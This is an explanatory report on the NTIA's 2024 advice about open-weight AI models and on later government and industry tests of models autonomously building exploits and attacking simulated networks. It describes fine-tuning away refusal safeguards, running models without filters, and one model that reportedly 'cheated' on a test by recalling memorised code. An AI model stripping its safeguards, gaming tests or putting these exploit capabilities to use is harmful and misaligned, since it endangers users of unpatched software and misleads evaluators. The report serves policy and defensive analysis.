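# Open AI model weights in cyber attack and defense since the 2024 NTIA report

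## What the NTIA asked and what it concluded

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. Attackers can use such a model to look for ways into other people's systems, and defenders can use it to find and close them first. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, considered whether the government should restrict the release of these models. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but it did not rule out future ones. It judged the added risk of cyber attacks from open weights to be unclear. NTIA advised the government to monitor the models while not restricting them for the time being.

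### Weights, flaws and fixes

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access only through an interface it controls, such as a website. Developers can also take intermediate steps, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages, but the distinction that matters for misuse is whether the public can download the weights.

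Safeguards are measures against misuse. Some are part of the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are outside the weights, such as input and output filters, user monitoring, and account bans.

Suppose a web server mishandles any request longer than its programmers expected. That flaw is a vulnerability. A program that sends such a request to take over the server is an exploit, and the maker's correction is a patch. Until a patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day, usually because the maker does not know about it. After the patch is released, each server stays exposed until its owner installs it, and that delay is the patch gap.

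Uplift is the increase in what a person or group can do because they have the model. It depends on the user's skill, so a model that helps a beginner a lot may not help an expert. The offense-defense balance is whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more once both have adapted to it, so a tool can favor attackers in its first months and defenders later.

### Why the government asked

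President Biden asked for the report in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights (Federal Register, 2023). A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The order counts it as dual-use if it has at least tens of billions of parameters and is, or could easily become, good at tasks that seriously threaten security. One of the order's examples is cyber attack by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Biden also named the removal of safeguards as a risk of open release and innovation as a benefit.

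The NTIA requested comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It based its findings largely on this feedback, and its discussion of cyber attacks includes no tests by the agency.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued (*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Later that month, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Neither of Trump's orders mentions the NTIA report, which contained little to rescind because it was nonbinding advice to a president. *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, described the report as far more positive about open models than Biden's order, but with much less power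 to set an agenda. The report's advice against restrictions has outlasted that order. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, which the document archive AGORA lists as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), left the choice between open and closed release to developers.

### How open weights could help attackers

The NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter describes four ways attackers can use open-weight models in cyber attacks. The first is social engineering, in which a model writes phishing emails or clones a voice to trick people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files. Attackers can also have a model search software for vulnerabilities and exploit them automatically. They can use one to write malware, such as viruses or ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Finally, they can use one to attack other AI models, for instance by flooding a model's training data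 with machine-generated text, or by developing a trick on an open model that also gets past a closed model's refusals. The agency also feared that there would be more attacks than law enforcement could handle.

The evidence behind this list was thin. For malware, it consisted of one case, in which the security company CrowdStrike had linked Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 to the theft of employees' logins. The NTIA wrote in its main text that Llama 2 "may have helped" the attackers, but in a note that it "has already helped" them. For automated exploitation, the agency cited a February 2024 study in which Fang and colleagues had language models break into websites without human feedback, but those models were closed. It also cited the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had judged a month earlier that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would still require human expertise in the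 near term. If so, any uplift would go mostly to attackers who were already capable.

People misuse closed models too, so the case against open weights depends on what releasing them changes. The NTIA pointed first to the removal of safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, and a little fine-tuning can undo a trained tendency to refuse. The agency cites October 2023 work in which Gade and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without making the model worse at other tasks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of training the whole Llama 2 family at around $6 million. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, sometimes with just a clever prompt, but the developer of a closed model can screen prompts, check the data customers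 use for fine-tuning, and improve both defenses over time.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it, because a downloaded model can run on a laptop or a private cluster. Every request to a closed model passes through machines that its developer controls. But Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that host open models for others know which models their customers run and could help with monitoring.

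No one can take back a release, because people who already have copies can pass them on even if the developer deletes the files from a distribution site. The NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central point of control.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether attackers prefer open models. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated groups that were using ChatGPT for cyber operations, and that keeping the model closed had helped it do so. The NTIA also noted that these groups had used a closed model although open ones were available.

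### How open weights could help defenders

Several properties of open models that worry the NTIA because they could help attackers also help defenders. A company that runs a model on its own machines can let it read network logs or unreleased source code without sending them to an outside firm. It can also adapt the model to one narrow job and shrink it to save money. The NTIA's example is Security-BERT, a model for detecting threats while protecting private data, though the agency acknowledges in a note that Security-BERT is too small to count as a dual-use foundation model.

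The agency also expected models' offensive skills to be useful for defense. A model that can find vulnerabilities for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, possibly at a scale that human reviewers could not match. Defenders who rehearse against realistic opponents (adversary emulation) also need lawful access to the models those opponents use. The claim about scale has weaker support than one might expect, because the works that the NTIA cites for it deal with fake news, watermarks and attacks on language models. None is about finding flaws in ordinary software, although a neighboring note cites one study of automated testing for deep-learning code.

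The NTIA ended this passage with a caveat that many developers do their most effective defense research internally. The agency did not develop the point, but it weakens the case for openness. If the best defensive work happens inside companies that have their own models, public weights add less to defense than the list of benefits suggests. The benefit would go to smaller organizations, which have no such models.

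### Marginal risk

To compare the two sides, the NTIA asked how much risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow, which is called the marginal risk. In an invented example, a gang with ordinary hacking tools breaks into ten companies a year. With a closed model, whose safeguards it sometimes gets around, it would break into twelve, and with an open-weight model, thirteen. The marginal risk of releasing the weights is one break-in a year, because the other twelve would happen without the release, including the two that the closed model makes possible. If companies then use the same open model to fix their own flaws and the gang's total falls to eleven, the release has made things safer, since there would have been twelve break-ins without it.

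The NTIA took its definition from Kapoor and colleagues, and public commenters generally agreed with the approach. The idea goes back to a policy brief by the same group, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University. Several of the 25 people who signed the paper worked for organizations that release or host open models, among them Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They set out six steps and tried them on automated vulnerability detection:

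1. Name the threat. Here it is attackers, from lone hackers to states, who use software to search other software for flaws.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Free tools already did part of this work, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a toolkit for testing break-ins. Attackers also start with an advantage, because they need only one flaw that works.
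3. Describe the defenses without open models. Defenders run the same tools on their own code, put several layers of protection behind one another, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The group knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. It also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because looking for flaws is legitimate work and a developer cannot easily tell a criminal from a security tester.
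5. Ask how hard the new risk is to defend against. Language models had already extended the reach of one popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and the offense-defense balance does not change dramatically as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. The argument is reasonable for the models of early 2024, but for later models its last assumption is nearly the same as its conclusion. They also acknowledged that the framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so it cannot settle by itself whether to release a model.

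The NTIA made the test stricter. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed weights, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and added by future models beyond what existing open models already allowed. The last condition makes sense because a government cannot recall old models. But it raises the baseline with every release, so a series of models could add a great deal of risk even if each added little over the one before. The agency did warn that the existence of unsafe models is no reason to release another.

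### The judgment and the advice

The NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk "remains unclear, and likely varies by attack vector" (the route an attacker takes) and by how capable the attacker already is. It thought open weights might help attackers most with social engineering and phishing in the near term. It saw reasons to doubt the marginal risk from other attacks, since tools like Metasploit were free online, attack methods had been spreading to less skilled people for years, and hackers might not think it worth the effort to rebuild their working methods around a new model. These reasons rest on few sources, chiefly the UK assessment and Kapoor and colleagues' paper, so that paper's agreement with the NTIA is not independent confirmation.

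The agency did not weigh attackers' gains against defenders' gains to estimate a net balance. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it wrote that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult, even with a perfect forecast of what models would be able to do. Its use of "unclear" therefore does not imply that the effects are small or that they cancel out.

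In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the NTIA compared three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It chose monitoring, with no restriction "at this time". The NTIA (2024) fact sheet limits this conclusion to systems then available. According to Fortune (2024), Alan Davidson, who headed the agency, told reporters the result was "a more balanced view" than the talk of danger a year earlier.

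The NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter describes the monitoring as a cycle. The government would first collect evidence through audits, research and a list of specific risks. Each risk would have warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a set of possible responses. Officials would then evaluate the evidence against the thresholds. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, they would act, perhaps by limiting the public to hosted versions of a model or by taking a measure that doesn't restrict the weights, such as improving phishing filters. The agency argued that a ban in 2024 would have cut off much of the evidence needed for such decisions.

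### Premises with a date on them

Some of this reasoning holds for open weights of any year, such as the point that nobody can recall a released model or monitor how people use it on their own machines. Other premises were specific to the models of 2024. At that time, no one was known to have automated vulnerability detection with an open model, and exploitation still needed human experts. Government tests of open models since then bear directly on the need for human experts.

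The capability lag, meaning how many months earlier a closed model reached the level an open one has now, was also specific to the time of the report. Commenters gave the NTIA estimates from six months to a year and a half, and Stability AI argued that the lag had already shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta and EleutherAI doubted that anyone could estimate it reliably. The NTIA called the lag the "policymaking runway" because policymakers can see from the leading closed models which abilities are coming, and restrictions work best before those abilities appear in an open model.

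The NTIA's analysis also assumed American leadership. It wrote that many US open models were better than most closed models from other countries, which meant a US restriction could have some effect. A year later, Interconnects described China as pushing open models the furthest, and a US rule cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. The NTIA had warned in general terms that restrictions would depend on other countries' cooperation.

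The plan also assumed that the government could carry it out. In July 2024, the NTIA said the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and much of its advice was to build that capacity while there was still time.

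## How capable open models have become at attack

In the spring of 2024, while the NTIA was preparing its advice, open models were of little use for breaking into systems. That April, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* tested models on 15 known flaws in real software. The paper was by Fang and colleagues, whose earlier work on websites the agency cited. Each model had a set of tools and the public descriptions of the flaws. OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, while GPT-3.5 and every open model in the test exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's rate fell to 7%. A little over two years later, an open-weight model took over a small simulated company network from start to finish without human help.

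### What the tests measure

Much of the evidence since then comes from two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The simplest tests are short tasks that each need one skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 such tasks, graded by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job who knows little about security. Only eight call for a specialist with ten or more years of experience, so the results for the hardest work come from few tasks.

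ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model builds exploits. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the benchmark uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score is based on 16 milestones. Early ones include reaching the flawed code and making it crash, and later ones include reading and writing memory at will. The highest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target, but a model can score 30% without ever achieving it.

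A cyber range tests whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range is in some ways easier to attack than a real company because its designers planted a path through it, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

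### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On the short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI tested open models released between January and September 2025, they were six to ten months behind closed models.

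Both models were further behind on The Last Ones. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best at cyber tasks even when new. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

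CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks overall. CAISI combines results from several benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam statistics that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, the higher-scoring one would solve it about 91% of the time.

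The gap is larger than average in exploit building. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April only to selected defenders, under the name Project Glasswing.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven.

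The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. This ability is limited, but it weakens the premise the NTIA took from British officials in 2024, that exploitation would still need human experts in the near term. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a criminal who can run the model many times, but in a monitored network the failed attempts could alert the defenders.

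On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Closed models had only just gained this ability. When Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the benchmark that spring, it succeeded on 21 flaws. The only other model to succeed, which The Decoder identified as GPT-5.5, did so on two.

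### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

If the figure for GLM-5.3 is right, the best open-weight score more than doubled in two months. But scores from different testers are only roughly comparable. GPT-5.5 scored about 27% or 34%, depending on the setup, in the results The Decoder reported, and 41% in CAISI's test. Like Z.ai, Japan's AI Safety Institute found a large improvement, with GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

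In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They also note that CAISI, in its own assessment published on September 17, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in how people see the risks of open models. Still, their finding agrees with an outside experiment by Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

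The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents. In these, a model has to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between several machines and repaired its own scripts.

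Closed models have been tested on the same benchmark, but their scores are the share of all runs they completed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. If every model was run on the same scenarios equally often, GLM-5.3 could have scored at most 23% (three out of 13) on that measure, because it never completed the other ten scenarios. That would put it behind both Mythos models, but it could have been on either side of Opus 4.8.

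### Finding flaws and finishing attacks

GLM-5.3 appears to have caught up with Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a well-known benchmark. It scored 84.5% against Mythos 5's 83.8%, according to Baptista and Chen. In each task, the model gets a description of one of 1,507 past flaws and has to write code that makes the program crash. It does not have to search for the flaw unaided, though people often describe CyberGym as a test of finding known vulnerabilities.

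Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers this test essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to work from, and the instructions don't make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw doesn't count. Two models with nearly equal scores near the top of such a test may still differ a lot in ability, as GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 did on harder tests. Besides the gap on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed 105 and 130 tasks in two timed tests of exploit building, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

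Other evidence suggests that open models are close to the frontier in finding flaws. The companies Semgrep and Graphistry found that GLM-5.2 did as well as leading US models at discovering vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The same model scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Epoch AI also reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

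A model's memory of public code may inflate such results. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, Pogorelec reports. That memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models. But a model might do worse on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

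Long attacks magnify small differences between models. Suppose all 32 steps of a range were equally hard. A model with a 93% chance of completing each step would complete about one attack in ten, while a model with a 98.7% chance would complete about two in three. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this helps explain how an open model can nearly match a stronger model on single tasks and still fail at most full attacks.

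### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed models in 2026 range from four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

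| Open model | Measure | About level with | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
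| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | Best closed models at the time | 4 months | Epoch AI |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cyber, while Epoch AI's two figures show a larger gap in cyber. They cover different models, but the choice of tests probably matters too. The cyber index that Epoch AI introduced in June initially combined about fifteen benchmarks, including cyber ranges and Irregular's long scenarios. An open model that is good at short tasks will look closer to the frontier on AISI's 70 tasks than on such a mix.

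The gap between open and closed models also depends on the date of the comparison, because closed models have improved in jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump, but AISI warned that its own result did not predict whether open models would match the jump. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview in exploit building, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench four months after Mythos Preview appeared. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 was still at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both results can be right, because GLM-5.3's developer concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws.

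Not every closed model made the same jump. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5, also released in April, was about three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at building exploits. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. That assumes open models can match the jump as quickly as they matched earlier progress.

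### What an open model adds for an attacker

The capability lag compares what models can do, which can differ from what they will do for an attacker. In the capability tests, the US and UK institutes used closed models with filters and other external safeguards switched off. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, and only vetted organizations could use Mythos 5 when GLM-5.3 came out. An estimate of an open model's marginal risk should compare that model with a closed model as ordinary customers get it.

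Safeguards did not prevent misuse of the open models in tests by UK AISI and CAISI and by Fasano and colleagues. The attempts that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards on. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. People who run the weights on their own machines can leave those systems out.

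An open model can add a good deal of risk while it is still months behind a closed one, but it would add little if the closed model's safeguards were easy to get around. In one of Z.ai's timed tests, Mythos 5, a closed model, completed 181 exploit tasks and GLM-5.3, an open one, completed 105. As a rough calculation, suppose that an attacker could use either model and that safeguards blocked a random share of the tasks on Mythos 5. The two models would be equally useful if 42% of the tasks were blocked, and GLM-5.3 would be more useful if the share were higher. An attacker can try again after a refusal, which makes the closed model more useful, but each attempt also gives the developer a chance to notice and ban the account.

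The NTIA's test also excludes what earlier open models already make possible. By that standard, GLM-5.3 improved on Kimi K3 at building exploits by much more than Kimi K3 had improved on GLM-5.2.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that unrestricted access matters more than peak ability. He expects a black market in hosting strong open models for criminals, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. The test results make this plausible, but they can't show that it will happen. They also don't measure how much the models help attackers, because the models worked alone and no test compared attackers with and without them.

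Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra runs help only if the model doesn't get stuck at the same step every time. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12.

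Attackers who run a model themselves need hardware powerful enough for it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-center chips, which are far more powerful than the laptop that can run a small open model. Many attackers who want to run the strongest open models will probably have to rent such servers, so hosting companies could catch some of them through the monitoring that Kapoor and colleagues suggested.

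## What defenders gain and why patching speed decides it

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until people confirm that it is real, report it to the maintainers, and write, release and install a fix. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, and each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw.

### Finding flaws

The largest reported gains come from closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain widely used software. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 the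 organizations had fixed.

Z.ai has published its own count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Axios reported that over 1,000 were critical or high severity, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives 1,097 of "medium-to-high" severity. Both descriptions come from Z.ai. Its launch announcement used "medium-to-high", as SemiAnalysis reports, but its public register listed the same 1,097 as critical or high on August 18, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The register is more detailed, so it is probably more reliable, but outsiders could check little of it because Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the flaws.

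This count is weak evidence of what public weights do for defenders. Outside security teams submitted most of the findings, and one company, Clouditera, submitted 56%. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public, so nobody could have found these flaws with a downloaded copy of it. Some teams may have used GLM-5.2, since Axios credits the count to Z.ai's GLM models in general.

Attackers can search open-source code as easily as defenders can. Defenders have the advantage with private code because they can show it to a model and attackers usually can't.

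### Confirming, reporting and fixing

A model's findings start as candidates, such as crashes that may or may not matter for security. CyberGym's search for new flaws produced 759 crashes, from which manual checks confirmed nine zero-days, noze reports. Newer models waste less of reviewers' time. Security firms working for Anthropic confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed from its Claude models.

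Those reviews are part of Anthropic's scan of open-source software, which is separate from its partners' work. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

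Outside firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six, and maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The patch rate is low partly because many reports were recent and Anthropic doesn't hear of every patch. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

But the people who fix open-source software are also overloaded. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Stanley (2026), a coordinator of vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, described the same strain in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

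Companies can move faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning tool used Opus 4.7, a closed model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Models can also draft the fixes. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla still has to check that each fix works and breaks nothing else.

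People who find a software flaw customarily give the maker up to 90 days to fix it before they go public. This custom is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this assumption no longer holds, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anthropic's experience gives his argument some support. The company lowered its total of reported flaws in November because many were duplicates of its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). If one company's models keep finding the same flaws, an attacker's model may find them too.

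### When a fix becomes a guide

Open-source projects often publish a fix in their source code before they release the version that contains it. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. This used to be slow work for specialists, which gave users time to update. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant analyzed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up turning published fixes into exploits. The researchers gave Claude models 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built exploits for two. The median time between the publication of these fixes and the release of a corrected Firefox was 19 days.

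The test was easier than a real attack because Xiao and colleagues told the models which code changes were security fixes and ran the JavaScript component without the browser's other protections. In June, few outsiders had the access to Mythos Preview needed to repeat the result.

Keeping source code secret no longer gives much protection. The group also tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system, giving it only the compiled programs. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those. A company that uses such ratings to schedule patches may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

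### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

By October, an open-weight model could exploit the patch gap in a complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3, which Lee also reported. The setup resembled an attack by someone with little skill and limited resources. GLM-5.3 got a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of that version's release, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It was first told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then chose the flaws and worked without help. An attack counted as successful if just opening a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

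GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of one more attack once the setup works, and a real attacker might also have to pay for some of the preparation.

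The six successes were not fully independent. Against the most recent versions, a flaw revealed by a published fix was not enough, and every attack also used the same unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder. Repeating the experiment on newer versions would show how much the result depended on that one flaw.

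Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the group spent around $100,000 on those as well. The group doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defense. Their experiment measured only attack, and the conditions suited the attacker because the group described the task to the model as a security exercise and no provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

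### How long users stay exposed

A simple calculation shows what faster exploits change. Count the days from the moment a fix becomes public:

exposure = days until the fix reaches users − days until an exploit is ready

If the result is negative, exposure is zero, because users have the fix before attackers have the exploit.

If an exploit takes two days to develop, the 19-day median for Firefox leaves users exposed for 17 days. If it took a month, as it often did in 2020, they would not be exposed at all. The real exposure is somewhat longer than 17 days because the 19 days end when Mozilla releases the new version, and users still have to restart their browsers.

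Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix that just misses one release waits seven days for the next, so if an exploit is ready two days after the fix becomes public, users are exposed for five days. If fixes become public evenly through the week and each one ships in the next release, the average exposure is about 1.8 days, and two fixes in seven ship before the exploit is ready.

Many devices get updates far less often. Hospitals and factories, for instance, may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown to update their equipment. If a device gets updates twice a year and a fix comes out just after one of them, the device is exposed for about 178 days.

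| Case | Days until the fix reaches users | Exposure with a 30-day exploit | Exposure with a two-day exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly release, longest wait | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Company PCs on Windows Autopatch | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Firefox, median in the June study | 19 | 0 | 17 |
| Device updated twice a year, longest wait | 180 | 150 | 178 |

(Windows Autopatch is a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies. It forces a restart on day 11.)

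Fast exploits therefore remove the protection people got from patching within weeks. Owners of devices that are patched slowly were already exposed for months, so the falling cost of exploits may matter more to them than the speed. An attacker who can build an exploit for $1,000 can afford to attack equipment that previously wasn't worth a specialist's time.

Defenders have more to gain from faster patching than attackers have from faster exploits. If developing an exploit took an hour instead of two days, exposure would grow by less than two days in every row of the table. Cutting ten days from Firefox's 19-day gap would reduce exposure by ten days.

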